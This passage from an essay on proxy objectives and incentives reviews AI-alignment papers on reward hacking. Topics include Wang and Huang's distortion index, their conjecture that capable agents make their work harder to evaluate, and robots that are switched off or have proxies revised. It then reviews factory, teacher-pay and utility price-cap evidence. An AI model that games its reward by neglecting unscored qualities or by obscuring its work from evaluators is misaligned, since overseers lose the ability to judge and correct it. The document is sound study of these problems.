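One remedy is to prevent the robot from changing the omitted attributes. Any increase in a suitably chosen proxy then raises utility by the same amount, because nothing else changes. However, the robot must avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is hard. The remedy may also leave no room for improvement. In the feed that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being take up 98 of the 100 units of resource, and the remaining 2 are already split optimally between the other two attributes.

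Another remedy is to let the person revise the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This does not help against the worst possible robot, which could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check. The best guarantee against such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps raise a counted one.

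With an efficient robot, the person should build the proxy from the attributes with the highest "sensitivity" (utility gained per unit of resource). Theorem 3 guarantees that, close enough to the current state, any improvement in this proxy also improves utility. In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2s), so at the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The designers' proxy is therefore the right one until the feed reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the robot. The person has to notice this in time, so the robot must change the world slowly compared with how often the person checks, and it must not interfere with the revisions.

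Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. In the example, trading diversity for revenue gives (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18, and trading well-being for engagement then gives (5, 5, 5, 5).

These results limit how many attributes a proxy can include but not which ones. The last step above adds community well-being to the proxy, although the designers had left it out because they could hardly measure it. Even without that step, the person has to know the sensitivities of the omitted attributes to see when the proxy needs changing. The interactive remedies are therefore better suited to cases where there are too many attributes to score at once than to cases where nobody can observe the omitted attributes.

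A developer can also limit how hard the system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses as its baseline a system that has no information about its environment or its designer's wishes, and is therefore useless but mostly harmless. The paper proves that even a proxy with very little information about those wishes can beat the baseline if the system optimises it only weakly. The result requires that some baseline policies turn out better than others, even though they all look equally good to the baseline system. In the model, a penalty for departing from the baseline weakens the optimisation, much as developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its pretrained version. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, but not how to find them.

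*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies a designer whose rewards depend only on coarse features of the output. For example, someone who wants a reading list with a particular balance of topics might only be able to ask for broader subjects. Giving copies of the same model different rewards and combining their lists can produce a balance that no single reward would. This resembles the economists' advice to divide tasks between workers, but somebody still has to know what to ask each copy for and how to combine the answers.

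### A fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a stronger claim. They use "reward hacking" for behaviour that scores well by exploiting gaps in the evaluation without doing what the designer wants. They argue that it is inevitable in any optimised AI system, whatever the training method, and that it follows from five axioms:

- The output has at least two attributes.
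- The evaluation covers fewer attributes than the output has.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a finite budget of effort.
- New tools bring new attributes, because tools interact in pairs.

Their design criterion was that no alignment researcher should be able to deny an axiom. Most of them are indeed hard to deny, but the proofs also use a specific model of the agent. It divides a budget B between N attributes, and effort eᵢ on attribute i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The designer gives attribute i a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each counted attribute a reward weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if it maximised the sum of vᵢgᵢ(eᵢ), where

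vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a counted attribute, and

vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ for an omitted one.

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. An agent with λ = 0 would do exactly what the designer wants.

Proposition 1 compares how the agent divides a fixed budget with the designer's ideal division. Under the model's assumptions, no omitted attribute gets more effort than in the ideal, and each gets strictly less whenever every attribute gets some effort in both divisions (part (a)). This is because the ratio vᵢ/wᵢ is 1 − λ for every omitted attribute and higher for every counted one. Only relative weights affect the division of a fixed budget, so the lower ratio puts the omitted attributes at a disadvantage. The other parts establish that the agent's division differs from the ideal and produces less value.

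### The distortion index

Wang and Huang call the ratio vᵢ/wᵢ the distortion index, and propose using it to predict, before deployment, which qualities a system will neglect. Developers can often calculate how a reward model's score responds to each quality, which gives the reward weights. Experts or users can supply the true weights. Comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation gives an estimate of λ. Wang and Huang use the index to explain why chatbots flatter their users and pad their answers.

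Two claims in Corollary 1 do not hold as stated. They are that, when every attribute has the same production function, a counted attribute with an index above 1 gets more effort than it should, and one with an index below 1 gets less than it should. In one example, there are three attributes, each with a true weight of 1, and the evaluation omits the third. The budget is 3, λ = 0.5, and quality equals the square root of effort.

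| | Reward weight | Distortion index | Effort | Ideal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attribute | 9 | 5 | 2.80 | 1 |
| Second attribute | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.175 | 1 |
| Third attribute | none | 0.5 | 0.028 | 1 |

With square-root production, the agent divides its budget in proportion to the squared effective weights vᵢ², which are 25, 1.56 and 0.25. The second attribute has an index of 1.25, so the corollary predicts that it will get too much effort. It actually gets less than a fifth of the ideal amount, because nearly all of the budget goes to the first attribute. The corollary can also wrongly predict too little effort. If the evaluation counts only the first attribute, with a reward weight of 0.9, that attribute has an index of 0.95 but gets 1.93 units of effort, almost twice the ideal.

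The corollary fails because it compares each index with 1, but under a fixed budget the indices of the other attributes also matter. In this example the correct threshold is the root mean square of the three indices, which is 2.99 in the table and 0.68 in the variant. The corollary's other claim, that an attribute with a higher index gets more effort than one with a lower index, holds only if the true weights are equal. If they differ, a trivial attribute with a high index can get less effort than an important one with a low index.

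The prediction is partly correct. Omitted attributes always have the lowest index, and with square-root production the index correctly ranks attributes by how their effort compares with the ideal. A developer could use the index to decide which counted attributes to watch most closely. It is less useful for omitted attributes, because they all have the same index and someone has to think of an attribute before listing it.

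Software already exists that offers a distortion index under Wang and Huang's name. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a library for examining the inner workings of reward models, with a module based on their theory. The module calculates something different, however. The user lists some qualities and supplies probes, which are pairs of better and worse answers, each labelled with the qualities it tests. The module works out how strongly the reward model separates each pair, combines the results into a coverage figure for each quality, and reports

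distortion = 1 − (coverage of this quality / coverage of the best-covered quality).

A high value here means a quality is at risk of neglect, whereas in Wang and Huang's index a low value does. The formula contains neither the designer's true weights nor λ. It measures each quality against the best-covered one, which therefore gets a distortion of zero however poorly the reward model covers it. A quality for which the user supplied no probes gets the maximum of 1 even if the reward model judges it well, so that value indicates a gap in the probes but not necessarily in the reward.

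As a direct test, Nadaf proposes building a reward model that leaves out one quality, calculating the index, training a system on that reward, and checking whether the predicted quality is the one that gets worse. The paper lists this among experiments not yet run. Its results on two existing reward models concern other parts of the library.

### Coverage as tools multiply

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems gain tools, such as search engines, databases and code interpreters. Each tool adds at least one attribute, whether the system uses it correctly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the system passes the output of one correctly to the other. With T tools, and a share α of pairs that interact, the number of attributes is at least

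T + αT(T − 1)/2.

If an AI system has T tools, with one attribute for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact, the number of attributes grows roughly with the square of T. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of attributes that evaluators can check tends to zero. Suppose a fifth of pairs interact and evaluators can check three attributes per tool. With 10 tools there are 19 attributes, and evaluators can check them all. With 100 tools they can check 300 of 1,090, or 28%, and with 1,000 tools only 3%.

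The calculation is correct, but it counts attributes without weighing their importance. A thousand unchecked interactions may matter less than one checked attribute, such as whether the system deletes the wrong files. The conclusion that evaluators cannot keep up also holds only if each attribute needs its own check.

Wang and Huang consider the objection that a single evaluator could judge the whole performance. They reply that one overall score gives feedback in only one dimension, however complex the evaluator is. But the agent in their own model responds to a single weighted sum, and it would divide its effort ideally if that sum included every attribute at its true weight. A single number can therefore cover many attributes, provided the evaluator can judge them.

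They also claim that distortion grows as coverage falls, citing Proposition 1. The proposition does not prove this, and in their model distortion can shrink as coverage falls. Suppose again that all true weights are 1, λ = 0.5 and production follows a square root, and that the evaluation counts one attribute with a reward weight of 1. If there are three attributes, each omitted one gets half of its ideal effort, and the agent loses 5.7% of the possible value. If there are a hundred, each omitted one gets 97% of its ideal effort, and the loss is 0.5%. A small reward on one attribute has little effect on an agent that otherwise gives all hundred their proper relative weights.

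The result changes if the evaluation puts all its weight on the attribute it still counts. With a reward weight of 100, the agent spends 99% of the budget on that attribute and loses 80% of the possible value. In this model, low coverage is dangerous when the few counted attributes carry strong rewards. Wang and Huang suggest testing their claim by giving the same model more tools and measuring qualities outside the evaluation. The test would need to hold the strength of the rewards constant.

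### What makes neglect inevitable in the models

With a fixed budget, extra effort on a counted attribute must be taken from other attributes, whereas in the economic models a bonus could make a teacher work harder overall. Wang and Huang compare the agent with an ideal agent that has the same budget, not with the system before training. If training also makes a system more capable, omitted attributes can improve while still falling short of the ideal, so users would see a better system even though Proposition 1 still held. In the example with one counted attribute in three, each omitted attribute gets 0.5 units of effort from a budget of 3. With a budget of 6 it gets 1 unit, which is as much as the ideal agent could give it with a budget of 3.

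Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent will spend part of its budget making its work harder to evaluate. They have not completed a proof, and they say the conjecture needs stronger assumptions than their axioms.

The argument depends equally on the model's assumption that effort on one attribute does nothing for any other. Wang and Huang acknowledge that careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence, and say that such links weaken the distortion without removing it. A link can also push an unscored attribute above its ideal level. Suppose one kind of effort produces accuracy and coherence equally, another produces confidentiality, and the evaluation counts only accuracy. With the same numbers as before and a budget of 3, the ideal is 2.4 units of the first kind and 0.6 of the second, but the agent chooses 2.7 and 0.3. Coherence ends up above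 its ideal level, and only confidentiality falls short.

In none of these models can an agent infer from the attributes its objective counts what its designer would want for the ones it omits. A person who learns that an employer dislikes broken vases, by contrast, will probably be careful with the mirrors too. Wang and Huang's agent gives every omitted attribute the same fraction of its true weight, regardless of what the evaluation rewards, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot gives omitted attributes no weight.

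Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a designer must supply before a very capable system can safely maximise a proxy. Their lower bound multiplies a measure of the information needed to identify a safe outcome by roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must list. The list is needed because the system may be unable to bring about any particular outcome. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe list might need millions or billions of outcomes. This first version of the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

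Marklund and colleagues then relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect generalisation within each group and none between groups. They argue that the required list would still be very long, but their argument adds the extreme assumption that a system able to bring about one outcome in a group can bring about all of them. Suppose instead that each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, and that each group contains ten million outcomes. The system can then almost certainly achieve something in any given group, and the number of safe groups the designer must list falls from about a million to about one. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

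## Experiments with workers and teachers

If quality falls after a firm introduces a bonus, the cause may instead be a rush of orders or the loss of its best staff. Researchers can rule out such explanations by deciding at random who gets the bonus and when. To detect neglect, they also have to measure something the bonus doesn't reward, preferably in secret, because workers who know that someone is checking quality have a reason to protect it.

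### Speed and care in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial of this kind in five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers did simple jobs on their own, such as packing wall clocks or wedging parts into clock modules. Their employers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the products and kept no record of who had made them, so workers risked little by being careless. The researchers hired inspectors, who secretly examined every unit and recorded each worker's mistakes hour by hour.

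A session usually lasted three days. On the first day everyone worked as usual. On the second, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, while the others received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. On the third day the two halves swapped. The bonus added about 40% to base pay.

The bonus raised output per hour by 16% compared with the thank-you letter. Most of the increase came from factories that paid a flat hourly wage, where output rose by 29%. In factories that already paid by the piece, it rose by only 4%. The table shows each group's defect rate (the share of possible mistakes that workers made) and the share of hours in which workers reached the bonus target.

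| | Usual conditions | Thank-you letter | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage: defect rate | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Hourly wage: hours on target | 7.9% | 51.1% | 87.1% |
| Piece rate: defect rate | 0.132% | 0.123% | 0.125% |
| Piece rate: hours on target | 14.6% | 23.2% | 30.5% |

Among workers on hourly wages, the defect rate was about a third higher with the bonus than with the letter. Hong and colleagues report a much larger increase, 97%, from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of all hours had no defects, and since zero has no logarithm, they added 0.0000001 to every rate. On that scale, going from no defects to one in a thousand counts as a ten-thousandfold increase. They say their results hold with other constants, but the raw averages, which come from the same workers in both rounds, are a better guide to the size of the effect. Across all five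 factories, the raw difference between bonus and letter is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.06).

The bonus may still have been good for the factories. Out of 1,000 steps that could go wrong, a worker on an hourly wage got about 24 wrong after the thank-you letter. With the bonus, the same worker would do about 1,290 steps in the same time and get about 41 wrong, which is 17 more mistakes and 273 more correct steps. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory gained unless one mistake cost it more than 16 correct steps were worth. The bonus was probably worthwhile if a mistake meant a badly packed clock, but it may not have been if it meant a burglar alarm that didn't work.

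The workers on piece rates showed no significant fall in quality, so in the published version of the paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report a statistically significant trade-off only for workers on hourly wages. They suggest that workers on piece rates were already close to their limit, so the bonus had little effect on them. That makes these workers a weak test of the two-task model. The jobs also differed between the groups. Even before the trial, the defect rate in the piece-rate jobs was about a fourteenth of the rate in the others, although under the model one would expect people who already earn more by working faster to be more careless.

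The thank-you letter, which offered no money, raised output by 21% among workers on hourly wages. In the regression, defects did not rise with output, and Hong and colleagues conclude that people in these jobs can work faster without making more mistakes. If so, the bonus lowered quality by giving workers a reason to take less care. However, the raw defect rate rose from 1.90% to 2.37% after the letter, so some of the drop in quality under the bonus may have come from working faster.

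### Whether anyone might notice

Hossain and List had earlier run an experiment in one of the same factories, on jobs where managers could observe quality. According to Hong and colleagues, a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality there. They also cite a trial by Chetty, Saez and Sandor, in which academics who refereed papers for a journal worked faster when it paid them for meeting a deadline. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before. Their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their identities, became slightly shorter. Shorter reports aren't necessarily worse, but the same people under the same incentive seem to have saved effort where they were anonymous.

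*Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) tries to explain why the evidence for neglect is so mixed. In its experiments, as Hong and colleagues summarise them, workers on a piece rate produced better work than workers on a flat wage. A possible reason, suggested by the title, is that workers often don't know how closely an employer can monitor them, and may assume that one who pays by the unit will also notice bad work. This can't happen in the two-task model, because the agent knows exactly what the principal can measure. The effect would presumably wear off if workers learned that nobody was checking.

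An employer may also see quality but be unable to write it into a contract. In *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, Fehr and Schmidt (2004) studied this situation in a laboratory with 66 students in Munich. Half played employers and half employees, with a new anonymous partner in each of ten rounds. The employee chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks. The employer's gross profit was ten times the product of the two efforts, so 12 units of effort brought in 360 tokens if the employee split them evenly but only 200 if 10 of them went into one task. The employee's cost depended only on total effort, which made the two tasks perfect substitutes in that cost.

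Employers could offer either a wage plus a piece rate for the first task, or a fixed wage with an announced bonus that they were free not to pay. If everyone were selfish, no employer would pay the bonus, and employees, knowing this, would do the minimum.

Employers nevertheless chose the voluntary bonus in 267 of 330 offers, and did better with it:

| | Piece rate on first task | Voluntary bonus |
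|---|---|---|
| Average total effort | 11.70 | 12.05 |
| How employees divided it | 8.95 and 2.75 | almost evenly |
| Employer's average profit | 67 tokens | 237 tokens |

Employees also earned more with the voluntary bonus. Under the piece rate they worked about as much in total but divided their effort differently between the tasks. The voluntary bonus gave them a reason to balance their effort, because employers paid about 25 tokens less for each unit of difference between the effort spent on one task and the other.

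However, trust often failed. A quarter of the employees with a voluntary bonus did the minimum on both tasks. Employers paid no bonus in 45 of the 175 cases where an employee put in a total effort of 10 or more. Employers also chose their own contracts, so those who offered piece rates may have differed from the rest in other ways. The main limitation is that employers saw both efforts before deciding what to pay. The result supports leaving pay to a manager's judgement when the manager can see quality but couldn't prove it in court. It doesn't extend to attributes the manager can't see, because the manager can't reward them this way.

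### Exam bonuses in Kenya and India

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) evaluated a programme in rural western Kenya, where a Dutch charity gave prizes to teachers whose schools did well in district exams. A random draw put 50 of 100 schools in the programme, which ran for two years. The prizes, such as a suit, a tea set or bed linen, were worth 21% to 43% of a teacher's monthly salary. They went to teachers at the schools with the highest average scores or the most improvement. To discourage schools from letting weak pupils drop out, the scoring formula gave pupils 15 for a multiple-choice exam they missed, below the 25 they would probably get by guessing.

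Scores on the prize formula rose substantially, but about two thirds of the increase came from more of the enrolled pupils sitting the exams. The dropout rate did not fall. Pupils did better in the district exams, but in separate exams not linked to the prizes, the estimated gains were small and statistically insignificant. Pupils also gained more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests they had learned test-taking techniques. Headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions, but teachers were absent as often as before. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework, but pupils' reports of homework did not differ from those in the comparison schools.

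*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports broader gains from an experiment in 300 rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, teachers could earn bonuses based on their own pupils' test results. In another 100, the bonuses depended on the whole school's results, and the remaining 100 served as a comparison group. The average bonus was about 3% of annual salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than those in the comparison schools. The average gain, 0.22, would move a typical pupil up about 9 places in a ranking of 100. Pupils in the bonus schools also did significantly better in science and social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses.

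Part of this may come from more money reaching the schools. Muralidharan and Sundararaman could check this because they gave other randomly chosen schools an extra teacher or a grant for materials. Those schools gained only 0.09 standard deviations over the same period, although the extra resources cost more than the bonuses.

### Spare time and transferable skills

The size of the reward does not obviously explain why the two programmes had different results. India's average bonus was about 36% of a month's salary, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes, although only 24 of the 50 Kenyan schools won one. Teachers responded differently in the two programmes. Attendance did not improve in either country, but teachers in Kenya held more preparation sessions, while those who turned up in India taught more, and more effectively.

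Neither trial found that pupils got worse at anything, probably because teachers had time to spare and could do the rewarded work without giving up much else. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite a national study of Indian primary schools in which a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching. In the Kenyan data, teachers were absent from school 20% of the time and from the classroom 27% of the time. Teachers in Andhra Pradesh typically teach every subject to one grade, so a bonus for mathematics could have taken hours from science if the teaching day had been full. Kenyan teachers hold preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, so they can add sessions without cutting lessons.

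Workers on hourly wages in the Fujian factories had spare capacity, since a thank-you letter was enough to raise their output by a fifth. That did not protect quality, because packing each unit faster leaves less time for care. A teacher with an idle hour, by contrast, can use it for mathematics without taking time from science.

Idle hours may explain the lack of harm, but they do not explain why gains spread to other tests in India and not in Kenya. Gains spread when what pupils learn for one test helps them on others. Learning to guess rather than leave a blank helps only in some kinds of exam, whereas a child who learns to read will do better in social studies too. Muralidharan and Sundararaman suggest that good teaching and teaching for the exam may be nearly the same thing in India, because exams are so central there. They add that frequent tests can help pupils remember even material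 that the tests leave out. An earlier version of the paper (Muralidharan and Sundararaman 2009) reports gains on "conceptual" as well as "mechanical" questions, so the pupils seem to have learned more than rote procedures.

Exams are central in Kenya too, where the results of the primary leaving exam are front-page news, so this can't be the whole explanation. The design of the rewards may have mattered. A Kenyan school could raise its score by getting a pupil who had learned nothing new to sit the exam. The Indian bonuses rewarded gains at all levels of achievement, and the researchers designed them to be hard to game. But the programmes differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which feature mattered.

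Muralidharan and Sundararaman also mention two American trials, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on pupils' learning. Like the experiment with piece-rate workers in Fujian, these trials are a weak test of the two-task model.

### After the trial and outside it

The Chinese workers knew that their bonus would last for one working day. The increase in output did not fade during that day, but a day is too short to show what a permanent bonus would do to quality. Managers might notice the extra defects and start tracing them, which would make workers somewhat more careful again. Or workers might find out how much carelessness goes unpunished and become even less careful.

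In Kenya, the gains on the prize formula disappeared after the programme ended, as one would expect if teachers had concentrated on the exams rather than lasting learning. Muralidharan and Sundararaman warn against reading too much into this, because the effects of almost all education programmes seem to fade once they stop. A follow-up in Andhra Pradesh covered pupils who had spent all five years of primary school under the bonus programme. Pupils whose teachers could earn individual bonuses scored 0.52 standard deviations higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies than pupils in comparison schools. For the same cohort, bonuses based on the whole school's results had no significant effect by the end of primary school. The follow-up is good evidence that individual bonuses did not gradually crowd out the subjects that earned no bonus, but it does not show that the gains would outlast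 the bonuses.

Average effects can hide neglect in one group. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Fryer and Holden in which pupils themselves earned money for academic work. Results that earned no money suffered among low-achieving pupils but not high-achieving ones.

A trial also leaves out some ways an organisation can respond to a permanent scheme. The Kenyan prizes counted only pupils enrolled when the programme began, and only teachers already working at the schools could win them. These rules protected the experiment's validity by stopping schools from recruiting strong pupils and stopping teachers from moving in to compete for prizes. A permanent scheme without such rules might improve a school's results by changing who studies and works there.

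The researchers also had to choose which unrewarded qualities to measure. The inspectors in Fujian checked finished products for mistakes, so they would have missed a worker who stopped helping colleagues or looking after the tools. Science and social studies carried no bonus in Andhra Pradesh, but they are still school subjects measured by tests. The opponents of test-based pay whom Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind worried about curiosity and creative thinking, and a pupil can gain half a standard deviation in science without becoming more curious.

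## Price caps and service quality in telephone and electricity networks

The trials with workers and teachers lasted from a few days to a few years. Telephone and electricity companies have worked under strong incentives to cut costs for much longer, and the results affect millions of customers. The evidence from these companies is weaker in one respect, because regulators did not assign price caps at random.

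### Why a cap can lower quality

Before price caps, most American regulators used rate-of-return regulation, which sets prices to cover a company's costs plus a return on its capital. If the company hired more repair crews, its customers eventually paid for them, whereas under a price cap the company pays for them itself and keeps any savings. When a monopoly's service declines, its customers can't switch to a rival as a shop's customers could, so they have to put up with the service or do without it.

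The company still has some reason to provide good service. Weisman (2002), in *Price Regulation and Quality*, shows that the company's gain from better quality is the extra sales multiplied by the profit margin on each sale. Suppose a telephone company serves 1,000 households at a capped price of £100 a year, with a cost of £80 per household. Faster repairs would cost the company £3,000 a year and be worth £5 to the average household, or £5,000 in total, so they are worth having. But if they persuade only ten more households to get a telephone, the company earns an extra £200 and will not spend the £3,000. If the regulator lowers the cap to £90, the gain falls to £100, so a tighter cap weakens the incentive further.

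Removing the cap would not solve the problem. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that an unregulated monopolist also tends to choose the wrong quality, because it considers its marginal customer rather than its average one. Berg and Lynch, in *The measurement and encouragement of telephone service quality*, apply the argument to telephones, where the marginal customer is the household closest to giving up its telephone. If that household values faster repairs at £1, the company can raise its price by £1 without losing anyone, but the extra £1,000 does not cover the cost. The company ignores the other households' larger gains because it cannot charge each household a different price. If the marginal customer cares more about quality than the average one does, the monopolist provides too much quality.

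Under rate-of-return regulation, a company earns a return on its capital, so it has a reason to provide the kinds of quality that depend on expensive equipment. Abel (2000), in *The Performance of the State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation*, a review written for American regulators, notes that this older system may have produced quality that cost more than it was worth. A decline in quality after a switch to price caps could therefore leave customers better off, especially if prices also fall.

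### British Telecom after privatisation

Britain put a price cap on British Telecom (BT) in 1984, when the government sold the former state monopoly to investors. The cap covered calls, line rentals and directory enquiries. By February 1992 these prices had fallen by around 27% in real terms, according to a minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1992).

Britain's telephone service was already poor before privatisation, though critics soon blamed privatisation for it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Newly privatized British companies draw fire from customers* reports that at the time of the sale, new lines were hard to get in the larger cities and repairs were slow. In July 1987 an MP said he had never heard so many complaints about telephones, and that public call boxes in his constituency were close to collapse (Hansard, *British Telecom*). Oftel, the telephone regulator, found in 1987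 that, as far as anyone could measure objectively, service had not got worse since privatisation until BT's engineers went on strike that year.

Call boxes then improved. Oftel reported on BT's service in September 1987, and by November it was preparing with BT to publish a new monthly survey of call boxes (Hansard (1987)). In May 1989 Lord Young, the minister responsible, said over 96% of boxes were working at any one time and their number had grown from 77,000 to 83,000 (Hansard (1989)). Publicity may have given BT a reason to repair them, but the timing alone is not proof that it did.

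A dispute about business repairs shows how hard it can be to tell a fall in quality from a rise in price. In October 1987 an MP complained that companies now had to pay extra for repairs to their lines. The minister, Kenneth Clarke, replied that priority repair had never been free (Hansard, 1987). He said BT had charged all subscribers for it, including households that did not use it, and would now charge only those who received it. A business that had relied on fast repairs would have to pay more or wait longer, even if its line rental stayed within the cap.

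### The American comparisons

American states adopted price caps at different times, so researchers can compare them. Abel counts four states with caps on their major telephone companies in 1990 and 37 in 1999. In 1991, federal regulators separately began capping what local companies charged long-distance carriers for network access.

In the first of the state studies that Abel reviews, Tardiff and Taylor compared service in 1990 using a consulting firm's index of several measures, including missed installations, faults, complaints and customer satisfaction. Companies in states with incentive regulation did no worse than those elsewhere, even where the plan contained no quality standards. However, "incentive regulation" included plans in which companies shared their profits with customers, and only four of the 23 states with incentive plans had price caps. The study also did not adjust for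 other differences between states.

In a 1998 paper, Ai and Sappington examined separate measures of service quality for 1992 to 1996. According to Abel, they found that companies took about five hours longer to fix household faults in states with price caps than in states with rate-of-return regulation, though the data on repair times covered only 1995 and 1996. They also found that complaints to regulators were 29.9% lower for households and 44.3% lower for businesses in the states with price caps. Abel judged the evidence mixed, and noted that the sudden collapse in quality some had feared had not happened.

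Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004), in *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality*, extended the comparison to 1991–2002. Incentive regulation was associated with faster installation, fewer faults and more satisfied customers, but also with more missed installation appointments and slower repairs. The table shows the size of some effects of price regulation relative to rate-of-return regulation, calculated from estimates in their technical appendix.

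| | Households, no local competition | Households, average competition | Businesses, average competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to install a new line | −1.3 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Fault reports per 1,000 lines | −21.5 | −23.6 | −1.6 |
| Hours to fix a fault | −0.4 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| Complaints per 100,000 lines | −15.1 | −8.5 | −5.8 |

Installation shows why a single indicator can mislead. Under price regulation, households got their lines sooner, but companies missed more of the dates they had promised. Companies normally kept about 98.9% of household appointments, and the same estimates imply a fall to about 98.5% at an average level of competition. An evaluator who recorded only one of these measures would see either an improvement in waiting times or a decline in kept appointments.

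Other work is also divided. In *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality* (2003), Sappington reviewed the literature and found that some aspects of service seemed to improve while others deteriorated. Weisman, citing Banerjee and Dasgupta (2001) among others, saw little or no evidence that price regulation had lowered quality.

Service quality seems to have fared worse under the federal caps. The access service that local companies sold to long-distance carriers declined in overall quality between 1991 and 2000, according to an econometric analysis of installation times, appointments kept, faults and repair times.

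### Why the results differ

The federal and state results do not directly contradict each other, because they cover different customers and make different comparisons. The state studies compare retail service under different kinds of regulation. The access analysis follows a service that was under a federal cap for the whole period, so a decline between 1991 and 2000 could be due to the cap or to something else that changed in the 1990s. However, a cap might lower quality gradually, which a study of one or two years would miss.

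Abel's description of the index that Tardiff and Taylor used does not mention repair times, the measure on which later studies found the clearest deterioration. If the index left them out, it could have stayed level while repairs got slower.

Complaints depend on more than service quality. Berg and Lynch point out that consumer activism or a hearing about a company's rates can prompt people to complain. Price caps usually mean fewer rate hearings, so complaints might fall even if service stays the same. Complaints also fell under rate-case moratoria, which suspend these hearings. That is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Customers' opinions can be unreliable too. When the telephone company GTE modernised some exchanges and greatly reduced static, customers there at first reported a bigger increase in static than other customers did. Six months later everyone reported less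 static, including people whose exchanges had not changed.

Even when evaluators agree on the measures, their conclusion can depend on how they combine them. Suppose that under rate-of-return regulation 1,000 household lines have 250 faults a year, each lasting 24 hours, for a total of 6,000 hours of faulty service. Applying the table's effects for average competition would give about 226 faults lasting 26 hours each, or roughly 5,900 hours. Service quality would then be worse if judged by average repair time, but slightly better if judged by the total hours of service customers lose.

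Researchers must also decide which differences between states to adjust for. The later studies adjust for how modern each network is, which makes the comparison fairer if some states had better equipment to begin with. But Ai and Sappington (2002), in *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry*, find that price caps were associated with more modernisation. If new equipment improves service, adjusting for it removes a benefit of the caps from the estimate. Abel adds that companies often promised to invest in return for the new regulation, so better service could come from the promise rather than the incentive.

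States also did not adopt price caps by chance, and companies in many states lobbied for them. A company that expected its service to improve might have lobbied harder. Ai and colleagues try to correct for this by predicting each state's regulation from facts such as the governor's party and the size of the regulatory commission's staff. With this correction, fewer of the differences were statistically significant. The correction works only if those facts affect service solely through the type of regulation, and a commission with more staff might well supervise service more closely.

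In the estimates without the correction, households under rate-of-return regulation got faster repairs where there was more local competition, but this relationship almost disappeared under price regulation. Weisman's theory suggests that competition in other markets could help protect service quality. A local monopoly that also sells mobile or internet service has to compete for those customers, who may choose another provider if their telephone repairs were slow.

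### How often the power fails and for how long

Electricity distributors can measure how often customers lose power and how long the outages last. In a 2010 study of American distributors, the economists Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka found that incentive regulation was associated with longer outages but not more frequent ones, and that explicit quality standards could offset the effect.

This result resembles the slower telephone repairs. A distributor that lays off repair crews saves money, and customers notice the slower repairs after the next storm. Replacing less old equipment or trimming fewer trees also saves money, but the extra outages may come years later. A study that finds no increase in the frequency of outages may therefore have ended too early to detect one.

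The form of a quality standard affects who gets better service. A standard for the average time without power treats every lost minute alike. A distributor with 10,000 customers might have a year in which 9,900 of them lose power for 30 minutes and the other 100, who live in a remote valley, lose it for three days. The average would be about 73 minutes. If the distributor can save money by restoring the valley last, it can offset the longer wait there with small improvements in town.

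A minimum standard would require the distributor to compensate any customer left without power for more than, say, 24 hours. This gives the distributor a reason to restore power within a day, but not to do it in two hours instead of twenty, and it may draw crews away from places where they could help more people. Italy's regulator uses rewards as well as penalties for continuity of supply, so a distributor that has met its target can still gain by improving further. A regulator can combine such a scheme with a minimum standard, since each addresses a weakness in the other.

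### One index for service quality

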